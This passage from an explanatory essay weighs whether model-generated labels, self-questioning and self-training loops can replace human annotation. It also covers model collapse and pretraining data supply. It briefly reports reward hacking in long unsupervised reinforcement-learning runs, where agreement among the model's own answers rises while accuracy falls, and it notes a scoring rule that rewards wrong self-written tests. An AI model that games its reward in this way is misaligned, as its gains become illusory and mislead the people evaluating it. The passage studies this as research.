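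In the same study, people labeled only 6 or 7 percent of the examples, chosen for where a human opinion would help most, and a model labeled the rest. Training on this mix worked better than training on human labels alone. Adding the same number of human labels to randomly chosen examples worked much worse. *RLTHF* attributes the advantage over all-human data to mistakes and biases in people's labels, which the selection process partly removed. If the result holds more widely, developers need about a fifteenth as many human preferences as before.

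*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, concludes that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue, but it bases this on the study by Lee and colleagues. The review also explains why a small human sample is worth keeping. Training on AI feedback replaces the probability that a person prefers one answer with the probability that a model does. Collecting more labels averages out random differences between the two, but it does not remove a consistent bias in the model, such as favoring long answers.

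A small sample of human labels can show how large an AI judge's bias is. Suppose the judge prefers the longer answer in 70 percent of 100,000 pairs. People judging 1,000 of those pairs prefer the longer answer in 60 percent, compared with 70 percent for the judge on the same 1,000. The judge chooses the longer answer about ten percentage points too often, and the developer can correct all 100,000 labels for that bias. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) develops a correction for biased AI judges and reports that it works better than simply mixing human and AI labels.

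AI judges can be least reliable on questions whose answers a program could check exactly. *HRLAIF* (2024) found that gpt-3.5-turbo's preferences were significantly less accurate on problem-solving questions than on open ones. This makes sense, because a judge often has to solve a mathematics problem to tell a right solution from a wrong one. That model is old now, and stronger ones will make fewer such mistakes. Even then, ranking nine answers to one question cost 0.32 yuan with the model, compared with around 150 yuan with three human annotators per pair.

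### Questions that a model asks itself

All these methods need somebody to provide questions or requests. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) replaces those with a single prompt naming the topic. A 3-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family acts as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes a problem, and the solver attempts it several times. The solver gets a reward of 1 for each attempt that matches the most common answer. The proposer gets a reward of 1 if some but not all of the attempts agree, which encourages problems of middling difficulty.

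For programming, the proposer also writes five tests, and the solver's reward is the fraction it passes. The proposer's reward is 1 if the solver passes some of the tests but not all.

| Test | Before | After rewarding correct format only | After self-questioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit multiplication | 79.1% | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| Linear equations | 44.0% | 55.3% | 60.0% |
| Codeforces programming problems | 32.0% | not applicable | 39.1% |

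Chen and colleagues conclude that the gains reflect better reasoning and not just better formatting. This is convincing for multiplication but less so for linear equations, where rewarding the format alone produced 11 of the 16 points gained. The rest is about five questions on a 100-question test. They also report the best test score each run reached in 100 training steps. Picking the best step requires an answer key, so the scores probably overstate slightly how well the method works.

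One of the paper's samples illustrates a familiar weakness of voting. The proposer generates the problem 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, which equals about 235.7. The solver calculates the division as 3.69 but keeps only the 3 and answers 235. If most of the other attempts also drop the fraction, training will reward the mistake.

Self-written tests have a different flaw, in that the scoring rule can reward the proposer for getting a test wrong. Suppose the proposer writes five tests and gets one expected output wrong. A correct program passes only the other four, so the solver earns 0.8 instead of 1, while the proposer earns full marks because the solver passed some tests but not all. The programming score still rose, so these mistakes can't have ruined the training, but they could matter more over a longer run.

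Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not correct consistent errors and that they had to adjust the prompts by hand. Getting the model to write tests in a usable format was especially fiddly.

### Running the code to get the answer

Self-written tests are flawed because the model has to predict what a program should output. Running the program to get the answer removes that source of error. Absolute Zero (2025) took a similar approach, in which a model invented tasks and solved them while a computer ran the code.

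*CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the idea to questions about cause and effect, for which true answers are scarce. Nobody can observe how large a patient's tumour would have been with a drug the patient didn't take, but a program can calculate it in a simulated world. A language model writes the simulation, adding one variable at a time and checking that the code still runs.

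In a toy version with made-up rules, the blocker level is 2 × dose + a, and the tumour size is 10 − blocker level + b, where a and b are hidden facts about the patient. A patient who took no drug has a blocker level of 1 and a tumour of size 11, so a is 1 and b is 2. If the same patient had taken a dose of 3, the blocker level would have been 7 and the tumour size 5. The program can produce any number of such questions with exact answers, so nobody has to label them.

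Astorga and colleagues report that a model improved at causal reasoning by training on simulations it had written itself, although they tested only one round of this. The answers are exact for the simulated world, but that world may not match the real one. When a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters turned a clinical stroke scale into code step by step, the code passed all checks and had the right causal structure in 52 of 100 trials, compared with 20 when the model wrote the whole program at once. If the aim is to teach a model real medicine, somebody still has to check that the code matches the scale.

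### Starting from a list of topics

*On-Policy Self-Training*, from October 2026, has the most complete comparison of self-written questions with human ones. The model receives only the name of a subject, such as abstract algebra, and writes a question, its reasoning and an answer. It then solves the question again without seeing that answer, and once more after rewording the question. If the answer changes either time, the method discards the question. It also discards questions the model gets right on every attempt, because the model would learn little from them.

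In the training step, one version of the model, the teacher, receives the question with the written reasoning and answer as a hint. Another version, the student, receives only the question and writes its own attempt. At each token, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so the two improve together.

Because the student never copies the generated answer directly, a wrong answer does less damage. The researchers switched off the filters and deliberately made 75 percent of the answers wrong. The student still scored 3.3 points above its starting score on a general knowledge test, while a model that imitated the answers scored 4.4 points below that starting score.

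The experiments used two small models from Google's Gemma 4 family, described in the paper as 2B and 4B for their size in billions of parameters. The table gives average scores over four benchmarks of knowledge, science, school mathematics and common sense. The models reasoned before answering.

| Source of the training data | 2B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 58.4 | 71.3 |
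| Human questions, model answers | 61.4 | 73.2 |
| Human questions, human answers | 62.8 | 75.3 |
| Model questions, model answers | 63.0 | 76.0 |

Human questions and answers gave no clear advantage overall in the table. They had an advantage when the models answered without reasoning first, of 1.0 point for the smaller model and 2.1 for the larger. They also helped the smaller model at school mathematics, where it scored 85.3 percent with human data and 80.9 with its own. The larger model scored almost the same with either, at 93.4 percent with human data and 93.0 with its own. The training methods behind the three lower rows are related but not identical, so the table doesn't prove that model questions are better than human ones.

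On the general knowledge test, the smaller model gained 10.2 points when answering without reasoning first. It still gained 3.1 points when the teacher saw no answer or reasoning, so some of the gain doesn't come from the content of the self-written questions. The researchers attribute this part to learning from an averaged version of the model.

The method still relied on human input. People chose the topics by hand to cover the subjects of the four benchmarks, and both Gemma models had already been through instruction training. However, training the smaller model on three subjects at once lowered its score on a separate set of harder mathematics problems by 4.9 points.

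### How far each kind of label has gone

Where something outside the model could check the answers, such as an answer key, tests or running code, model output has beaten ordinary human solutions or made them unnecessary. Where the labels depended on judgement alone, models have come close to crowdworkers on average, but researchers still used people to choose the judging model's instructions, correct its biases and measure the outcome. Mathematics can belong to either group, because a model that votes on the answers to questions it wrote itself has no answer key, even though each question has a single right answer.

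None of these experiments tested whether a model can replace the lawyers and doctors who write rubrics.

| Kind of label | What checks it | How far models replaced it | What people still supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact checks** | | | |
| Worked solutions in mathematics and programming | Answer key or tests | Fully, for problems the model can sometimes solve; one model solution taught more than one human solution | Problems, answers and tests |
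| Long reasoning | Answer key or tests | Fully for correctness, partly for readability | Questions, answers and some rewriting |
| Answers to causal questions | Running a simulation | Fully inside the simulation | Checks that the simulation matches reality |
| **Judgement** | | | |
| Everyday instructions | Rules against duplicates and bad formatting | Almost fully, from 175 human examples | The first examples |
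| Answers to everyday instructions | No reliable check in 2022 | Partly; 58 percent of GPT-3's were acceptable | Better answers, through a model trained on human labels |
| Preferences about summaries | Another model | Almost fully | Examples for choosing the judge's prompt |
| Preferences about conversation | Another model with written principles | Mostly, with mixed results | Principles, and perhaps 6 or 7 percent of the labels |
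| Whole sets of questions and answers | Agreement among the model's own answers | Almost fully on average, in small models | Topics, prompts and earlier instruction training |

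## Whether the gains continue over repeated rounds

The case for much shorter timelines depends heavily on whether a self-trained model can write better data, train on it and improve again. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google with a closed loop, in which a model was given puzzles without answers and had to produce every solution, verdict and piece of feedback itself.

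### Three rounds of logic puzzles

Each puzzle describes a group of knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The solver has to work out who is which. Suppose Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that both of them are knaves. Bob can't be a knight, because a knight wouldn't call himself a knave. So Bob is lying, which means they aren't both knaves, and Ann must be a knight. Each extra person doubles the number of combinations, from 4 with two people to 256 with eight.

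The model writes eight solutions to each puzzle as the generator, then judges each one 16 times as the verifier. With a threshold of 60 percent, a solution counts as good if at least 10 of the 16 verdicts are favourable and as bad if at most 6 are. The method discards the rest, pairs good solutions with bad ones, and trains the model to prefer the good ones. For comparison, Qi and colleagues ran the same training with the true answers in place of the model's verdicts.

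The table shows the results for Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 4 billion parameters. The easy puzzles had two or three people, the harder ones four or five, and the test puzzles two to eight.

| Training | Accuracy on test puzzles |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| Own verdicts, one round on easy puzzles | 40.7% |
| Own verdicts, two rounds on easy puzzles | 43.3% |
| Own verdicts, three rounds on easy puzzles | 44.1% |
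| Own verdicts, easy puzzles and then harder ones | 44.8% |
| True answers, one round on easy puzzles | 46.6% |
| True answers, easy puzzles and then harder ones | 53.3% |

The three rounds added 9.7, 2.6 and 0.8 points. The last gain is smaller than the variation between repeated test runs, and it comes from the best of four thresholds. With each of the other three, the model was worse after the third round than after the second.

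At its best, the closed loop gained 13.8 points, about 62 percent of the 22.3 that true answers added. When the model used its own verdicts on the easy puzzles and then true answers on the harder ones, it reached 53.3 percent, the same as with true answers throughout. In the opposite order, it reached 48.0 percent at best. If this pattern holds generally, self-generated labels can replace human ones early in training, but developers still need an outside check later.

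### Why some models got further

Gemma 3 12B came much closer to the result with true answers. It rose from 47.5 percent to 52.8 percent, compared with 53.6 percent with true answers, so it achieved about 87 percent of the gain that true answers gave. In this version the verifier also explained what was wrong, and the generator revised its solution. However, the 53.6 percent comes from a single round. A second stage with true answers had given the 4B model another 6.7 points, so the 12B model may have been further from its limit than the comparison suggests.

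The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, rose only from 7.8 to 8.4 percent, and most thresholds made it worse. With true answers, it reached 12.5 percent. Size doesn't fully explain the small gains, because Qwen2.5-7B, which is larger than Gemma 3 4B, rose only from 17.3 to 19.4 percent, compared with 30.6 percent with true answers.

The quality of the verifier explains much of this. Qi and colleagues gave the Gemma verifiers 50 correct and 50 incorrect solutions. The 1B model accepted 16 of the correct ones and 15 of the incorrect ones, so its verdicts contained almost no information. The 4B model was only slightly better, accepting 26 correct and 21 incorrect solutions, but after one round of training it accepted 31 correct and 9 incorrect. The verifier had improved along with the generator, which is necessary for the loop to continue. But it still rejected 19 of the 50 correct solutions,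 and the model can't learn from correct solutions that it rejects.

Larger models may sustain the loop for longer. With the best of four prompts, Gemma 3 27B judged about 90 percent of puzzle solutions correctly, while the 4B model reached no more than 60 percent with any of them. The 27B model's accuracy still depended heavily on the prompt, falling to 68 percent with a different one. All these models are small by 2026 standards, and the trend from 1B to 12B suggests the plateau may not be a fixed limit.

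The gains were modest outside the puzzles. Qi and colleagues trained the 4B model on 20,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, a collection that includes proofs and science questions with no automatically checkable answer. The model's score rose from 75.8 to 77.4 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems and from 84.5 to 87.4 percent on word problems with tables, but didn't improve on school mathematics. Doubling the examples to 40,000 brought little further benefit and slightly lowered two of the scores.

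### What happens in a longer run

Three rounds is a short test. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) ran reinforcement learning for much longer. They trained a small Qwen3 model on about 17,000 mathematics problems, rewarding it whenever its answer matched the majority of its own attempts. At first this worked as well as rewarding correct answers, and sometimes better. Later, the model's attempts continued to agree more with each other while accuracy fell. Even with the most stable settings the team could find, accuracy still declined after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

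Their analysis shows why repetition makes the model so sure of itself. If p is the probability of the majority answer, a full update would change it to

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β controls how strongly training holds the model to its previous version. Suppose e^(1/β) is 2, so that each update doubles the odds of the majority answer. An answer that starts at 40 percent then rises to 57, 73, 84 and 91 percent. Real updates move only part of the way, but in the same direction, whether the majority answer is right or wrong.

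Training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to reward hacking. He and colleagues suspect that the model can fit a few dozen answers without changing its general behaviour, but has to change much more to fit thousands. These results cast doubt on whether a model's own votes can replace a large human dataset.

The team also chose 32 problems on which the majority answer was nearly always wrong and trained the model on those answers. The model still got better at problems from other competitions. Training had made it more confident in general, and its preferred answers were right more often on those problems than on the 32. A rising test score therefore doesn't prove that the self-generated labels were correct.

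The closed loop lasted longer on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A solution takes search to find but only arithmetic to check. The model judged its own solutions, and its accuracy kept improving over the run. A version already trained to follow instructions rose from just over 60 percent to more than 80 percent. He and colleagues class this as an external reward, which is a loose use of the term because the model did the checking. The result suggests that the loop can run for longer when a task is much easier to check than to solve.

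### Model collapse

The better-known meaning of "model collapse" concerns models that learn from text earlier models wrote. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) traces the concept to Shumailov and colleagues, who published their main paper on it in *Nature* in 2024. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes the collapse to a progressive loss of information about the real data.

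Rare topics are the easiest to lose when each model learns only from the previous model's text. Suppose one human document in 100 mentions a certain rare disease, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 100 documents. There is a 37 percent chance that none mentions the disease. If none does, a second model trained only on those documents will learn nothing about the disease, and neither will any model trained only on the second model's output. Other rare topics are lost in the same way, so the text gets less varied with every generation.

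The standard mathematical example replaces the language model with a bell curve. Each generation draws n numbers from the current curve and fits a new curve to them. With the usual maximum-likelihood fit, each generation multiplies the variance, a measure of the curve's spread, by 1 − 1/n on average. If n is 100, about 37 percent of the original variance remains after 100 generations and less than 1 percent after 500, and the curve eventually narrows to a single point.

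Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that collapse depends on discarding the old data. When they added each generation's text to the human text instead of replacing it, the models did not collapse. In the example above, the human documents about the disease would stay in the collection. If every generation added as much text as people had originally written, the human share would fall to a tenth after nine generations, but the next model could still learn from those documents.

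Later work has qualified this. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites results in which accumulating too much synthetic data produced a worse model than training on real data alone. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites a finding by Dohmatob and colleagues that collapse can persist when real and synthetic data are mixed. Some of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) reserves "total collapse" for a complete loss of information about the original data, and a model can get noticeably worse without reaching that point. Keeping the human data may prevent a runaway decline, but the synthetic data may still make the model worse.

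Both sides of this debate mostly study models trained on unfiltered output. Self-training usually filters the output first, and a reliable filter can restore lost information. The projects that trained GPT-J and PaLM 2 on their own solutions also started each round of fine-tuning from the original model, so damage to the weights in one round didn't carry over directly to the next. For fine-tuning with a reliable filter, a plateau like the one in the puzzle study seems more likely than collapse.

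### Does training add abilities or make them reliable?

Some researchers think the gains level off even when the answers are true, because reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do. They test this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then for that problem

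pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves one of them in 50 percent of its attempts and the other in 2 percent. After training, it solves the first in 95 percent and never solves the second. The table gives the model's average score.

| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 47.5% |
| 8 | 57% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

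With one attempt the trained model looks almost twice as good. With 256 attempts it solves only half of what it used to.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning when given one attempt or a few, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. On a university-level science and mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

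With so many tries, a base model could reach the right answer by guessing, so Yue and colleagues read its solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution contained correct reasoning. They also found that distillation from a stronger model, unlike reinforcement learning, raised the success rate at every number of tries.

The closed loop had the same effect in the puzzle study. Over three rounds, Gemma 3 4B's single-attempt score rose from 31.0 to 44.1 percent, while its pass@32 rose only from 78.0 to 78.8. The model could still gain a lot by becoming more reliable, but self-training wasn't adding to what it could solve.

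A more recent experiment suggests that a model may need to change only a few of its tokens to solve more problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a small Qwen3 model, which solved 10.0 percent of 120 competition problems, with a trained version that solved 19.3 percent. They let the base model write, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This replaced about 4 percent of tokens and raised the base model's score to 18.4 percent. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, raised its score to 13.2 percent by itself.

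### Evidence that training can add abilities

The best-known reply came from ProRL, a 2025 project that ran reinforcement learning for thousands of steps. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) explain in *RL Grokking Recipe* that ProRL expanded what a model could solve on tasks where the base model had been poor, such as puzzles with letters drawn on a grid. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *BroRL* that these gains plateaued too, after about 3,000 steps, and that performance declined with further training. When they increased the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 512, the model started improving again.

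Training can only reward solutions that the model produces, so more attempts help by making rare solutions more likely to appear. When training misses a correct approach, it may make that approach rarer by strengthening others. Consistent with this, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) finds that the losses are concentrated on problems that the base model solves only occasionally. Keeping the model close to its base on those problems gave better results than ordinary reinforcement learning, whether the model had one attempt or many.

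*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that a model sometimes can't get better at some problems without getting worse at others. Suppose a model chooses between two strategies, each of which solves problems the other can't. If training makes it choose the first more often, it chooses the second less often and becomes less likely to solve the problems that need the second. The theorem assumes that training only reweights strategies the model already has, so it can't show whether training ever produces a new one.

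Sun and colleagues have the strongest evidence that the gains continue. They turned an old browser game about sorting robots into a programming language that no model could have seen in pretraining. On one family of puzzles in this language, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters solved none in 128 attempts per puzzle. Ordinary reinforcement learning also failed, because there were no successes to reward. The team therefore first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The model still solved less than 1 percent of the puzzles for about 450 steps, after which its score rose sharply and eventually reached 100 percent.

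The model might already have been able to solve the puzzles before training, but too rarely for the test to show it. With a one in 10,000 chance of success per attempt, it would fail all 12,800 attempts, 128 at each of 100 test puzzles, about 28 percent of the time. This possibility matters little in practice, because going from one success in 10,000 attempts to success nearly every time is a new ability for users. The new skill did have limits. Trained models in the same study handled harder and recombined versions of familiar tasks but did badly when a task needed a different kind of strategy.

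Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer a convincing way to reconcile most of these results. They pretrained very small models on artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, so they knew exactly what the pretraining data contained. Further training on problems in that range improved pass@1 but left pass@128 unchanged, much as Yue and colleagues had found. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could just about solve, raised pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points. Problems with 17 to 20 operations were too hard to be useful for training.

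Researchers disagree about how much the model must know beforehand. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning taught a model to solve chains of three to five problems only if it had already seen chains of two. Without those examples it didn't improve, although it could solve the individual problems. But in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), models that practised number puzzles with three or four numbers got much better at puzzles with five, and also found types of solution that the researchers had kept out of training.

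A small amount of outside data can help a model improve where ordinary reinforcement learning does not. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points across five models. They then ran three rounds in which each model first studied a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems at the edge of its ability and then practised. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models. The outside data had to cover the right problems, which developers had to identify again as the model improved.

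For timelines, reliability may be almost as valuable as new abilities. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes a 20-step task only 12 percent of the time, if errors are independent and it can't correct them. At 99 percent per step, it completes the task 82 percent of the time. In a related result from *h1* (2025), a model practised on chains of school mathematics problems and then solved longer chains that its starting version couldn't solve even in 128 attempts, although every step could be described as a skill it already had.

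### Games and formal proofs

AlphaZero's self-play at board games shows that improvement can continue past human level without human examples. The rules determine the exact result of every finished game, however strong the players become, and self-play keeps providing a suitable opponent. A language model has neither advantage when it votes on its own answers to a fixed set of questions.

Yue and colleagues say this success in games led many people to expect the same from language models. They suggest that current methods may fall short because they explore the enormous space of possible texts poorly, or because models rarely act over many turns in an environment that responds. If either explanation is right, better methods could still improve the results.

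Formal mathematics is closer to a game than most language tasks are, because a proof checker such as Lean can verify in seconds a proof that may take a mathematician years to find. AlphaProof, an example given by He and colleagues, trained on millions of problems that software had translated into formal language. Translation mistakes do less damage than one might expect, because a mistranslated problem may differ from the original but is still a precise statement, and the checker can tell whether a proof of it is valid.

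AlphaProof is therefore good evidence for combining machine-made problems with an exact check, but much weaker evidence for having a model mark its own work. When an AI system proves a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove, the proof alone doesn't show how much self-generated data contributed. Human mathematics in the pretraining text, problems and solutions written by experts, or a very long search for the proof could also explain the result.

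## Which kind of data holds progress back

The 2022 commenter expected much shorter timelines only if fine-tuning data was the main constraint on progress. The main constraint could instead be pretraining text, tasks with graders, or compute.

### The stock of human text

In November 2022, a month after the comment, *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI) projected that developers would use up high-quality pretraining text before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. It counted about 10 trillion tokens as high-quality, roughly half from the web and half from curated sources such as books and scientific papers.

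Two years later the group raised its estimate thirtyfold. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Two findings by other researchers explain most of the increase. Carefully filtered web pages can train models better than curated text, which multiplied the estimate by five, and a model can go through the same text several times with little loss, which multiplied it by another two to five. Together these changes raise the earlier 10 trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion. Because the new estimate includes an allowance for repetition, there is less distinct text than the 300 trillion figure suggests.

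When developers exhaust the stock depends on how fast their datasets grow. Villalobos and colleagues combined past growth in dataset sizes with a projection from compute. The best model for a given amount of training compute uses roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the ideal dataset grows with the square root of compute. The combined projection gave an 80 percent chance that developers would exhaust the stock between 2026 and 2032.

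Many developers use more text than this, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues expected the stock to run out by 2027 if developers overtrained models by a factor of five, and by 2025 if they overtrained them by a factor of a hundred.

Published models from 2026 are still well below the limit. ForkLog reports that DeepSeek pretrained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens, over twice as many as the base model of R1. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model pretrained on 30 trillion tokens. Both figures are about a tenth of the estimated stock of 300 trillion. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that frontier training compute is growing fivefold a year. If training data grows with the square root of compute, it grows about 2.2-fold a year, and a developer with 32 trillion tokens in April 2026 would reach 300 trillion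 in early 2029.

The largest developers may be closer to the limit. According to the essay *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, frontier models are up to 100 times overtrained. If that is right, the 2024 projection implies that some companies have already reached the limit, but most of them don't publish the size of their datasets.

Reaching it wouldn't stop progress at once. The standard formula for a model's prediction error, from DeepMind's Chinchilla work, is

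L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. If D stops growing, the last term stays where it is, but a larger N still shrinks the middle one. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could bring gains worth up to 100 times more compute before they level off. At fivefold growth a year, that is a little under three years' worth.

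Developers may run short of varied data before they run short of text. Microsoft AI trained two models with 23 billion active parameters on different mixtures, each for about 20 trillion tokens. One mixture favoured science and mathematics and took 11.8 percent of its text from two good but repetitive sources. The other favoured code and took 0.3 percent from them. In smaller models and early in the large run, models trained on the science mixture were better at predicting science text, but the model trained on the code mixture overtook its counterpart about halfway through the large run. Microsoft suspects that the repetitive sources caused the reversal. If so, a small experiment can make a narrow dataset look better than it is.

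### Stretching the text with a model's own writing

Self-generated text can also help with pretraining. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a Stanford dissertation, tests a method called Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining. It starts from the observation that ordinary pretraining treats every document separately, although many are related. For example, a program implementing the transformer, the design behind modern language models, is about the same idea as the paper that introduced it, but nothing in the training connects the two.

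The method first searches the pretraining collection for pairs of similar documents. It then takes a model already pretrained on that collection and trains it further to write one document of a pair when given the other. In symbols, it maximises the sum of

log p(d₂ | d₁)

over all pairs, where d₁ is the document given and d₂ is its partner. Finally, the model writes new partners for documents from across the collection, and a fresh model trains on the human and synthetic text together.

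In one example, the model started with a forum post reviewing coffee houses in San Diego. Instead of paraphrasing it, the model wrote an essay about espresso machines and coffee beans, and a promotional piece comparing San Diego's coffee with New York's. According to Yang, the model has to work out the underlying subject of the first document before it can write a second one about it.

Yang compared this with repeating the same human text about 20 times and with training on much more human text. The scores are average accuracy on six question-answering benchmarks.

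| Model size and training tokens | Distinct human text | Synthetic text added | Repetition only | With synthetic text | With much more human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 10 billion | 75 billion | 47.7% | 50.0% | 53.2% |
| 3 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 50 billion | 125 billion | 55.4% | 56.2% | 57.1% |
| 6 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 50 billion | 250 billion | 58.3% | 59.6% | 60.6% |

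The synthetic text recovered 42, 48 and 58 percent of the gain that more human text would have brought. The extra signal was already in the collection, but ordinary pretraining had not extracted it, so the result is consistent with the data processing inequality.

The absolute gains are small, at 0.8 to 2.3 points. The comparison also holds the number of training tokens equal but doesn't count the compute used to write the synthetic text. In the two larger experiments, the best case had only 482 billion distinct tokens, about ten times the 50 billion rather than the 20 times that the percentages are meant to represent. A smaller test suggested this hardly matters, since 200 billion tokens used twice worked about as well as 400 billion used once. A separate small model made by Alibaba found the pairs, although it wrote none of the text.

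The synthetic documents were also less accurate than the real, human-written ones, though they improved with scale. Factual errors appeared in 15.1 percent of the synthetic documents in the smallest experiment, 8.7 percent in the next and 6.5 percent in the largest, compared with 1.8 percent of the real ones.

Developers already use model-written text on a large scale, though often from a different model. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* reports that a model had transformed 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens in the Nemotron-CC collection. Among other things, the model rewrote low-quality pages in the style of Wikipedia and turned good ones into questions and answers. Microsoft, by contrast, used no model-written text in pretraining and tried to remove any that had got into its sources. It reports that the finished model is competitive with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6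 on a wide range of benchmarks. Pretraining at the scale of 30 trillion tokens therefore doesn't require model-written text.

None of this replaces annotators, because developers never paid people to write pretraining text and could not easily start. A trillion tokens is about 800 billion words, which would cost $40 billion at five cents a word. By comparison, the human demonstrations for InstructGPT came to roughly half a million tokens. A company can hire more people to write demonstrations, but if it runs short of web text, it has to make better use of what it has, find private collections or have models write more.

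### Better text or better algorithms

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the compute needed to reach the same ability falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. People often call this algorithmic progress. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that much of it comes from better data. Millidge counts reinforcement learning on checkable answers as a real algorithmic advance, but one that depends heavily on its datasets.

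*Pretraining progress is mostly data* tested this by combining open training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. At a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, updating the text from 2019 to 2025 cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, while updating the recipe over the same period cut it by a factor of 3.7.

Multiplying the two gives 44, but the new text and the new recipe together produced a saving of only about 15 times, or 1.57 times a year for six years. Their benefits therefore overlap, and the share due to data depends on which change is counted first. If the text is counted first, it accounts for a factor of 12 and the recipe for a further 1.25. If the recipe is counted first, the text adds a factor of about 4. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for between about half and nine tenths of the gain.

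*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of measured efficiency gains, again on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer. Most of the rest comes from Chinchilla's better balance between parameters and text. These findings are compatible with the experiment with yearly recipes, which left out both of these gains because it began with GPT-2, already a transformer, and used the best balance for every recipe. The 2025 paper, in turn, did not measure the gains from data. Together, the two results suggest that data has been the larger source of progress in pretraining since the transformer.

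Both results are uncertain at larger scales. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows from 6.3 times at 10¹⁵ operations to 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶, and the much larger figures for frontier models are extrapolations. The advantage of well-filtered text may shrink as models grow, since larger models have more capacity to spare for bad pages.

The better data in this experiment was mostly better-filtered web text, with no annotation or synthetic text. The experiment shows that pretraining data mattered a great deal. This makes it less likely that fine-tuning examples were the main constraint, so the research does not support the 2022 forecast.

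### How developers divide their compute

The amount of suitable data a training stage needs grows with its compute. InstructGPT's fine-tuning needed very little data, and most progress at the time came from larger pretraining runs. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates that OpenAI increased pretraining compute a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4. OpenAI increased it another tenfold for GPT-4.5 but soon retired that model.

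Developers then moved to reinforcement learning. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year, while models without such reasoning have improved by only 6. Kourabi and Patel point out that OpenAI didn't change its pretrained base for much of that time.

It is harder to say how much compute reinforcement learning now takes. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an agency's blog post, reports that the coding company Cursor used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than on pretraining the base model. The post says the same of frontier companies generally, but Epoch AI considers the public figures too limited to establish a trend.

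Even a full breakdown of the final training runs would leave out most of the spending on research and development compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs, including later training, took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute budget in 2024. The share was 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, both Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, unreleased models, generating synthetic data and other work. The usual figures for training a model therefore leave out the compute used to produce self-generated data.

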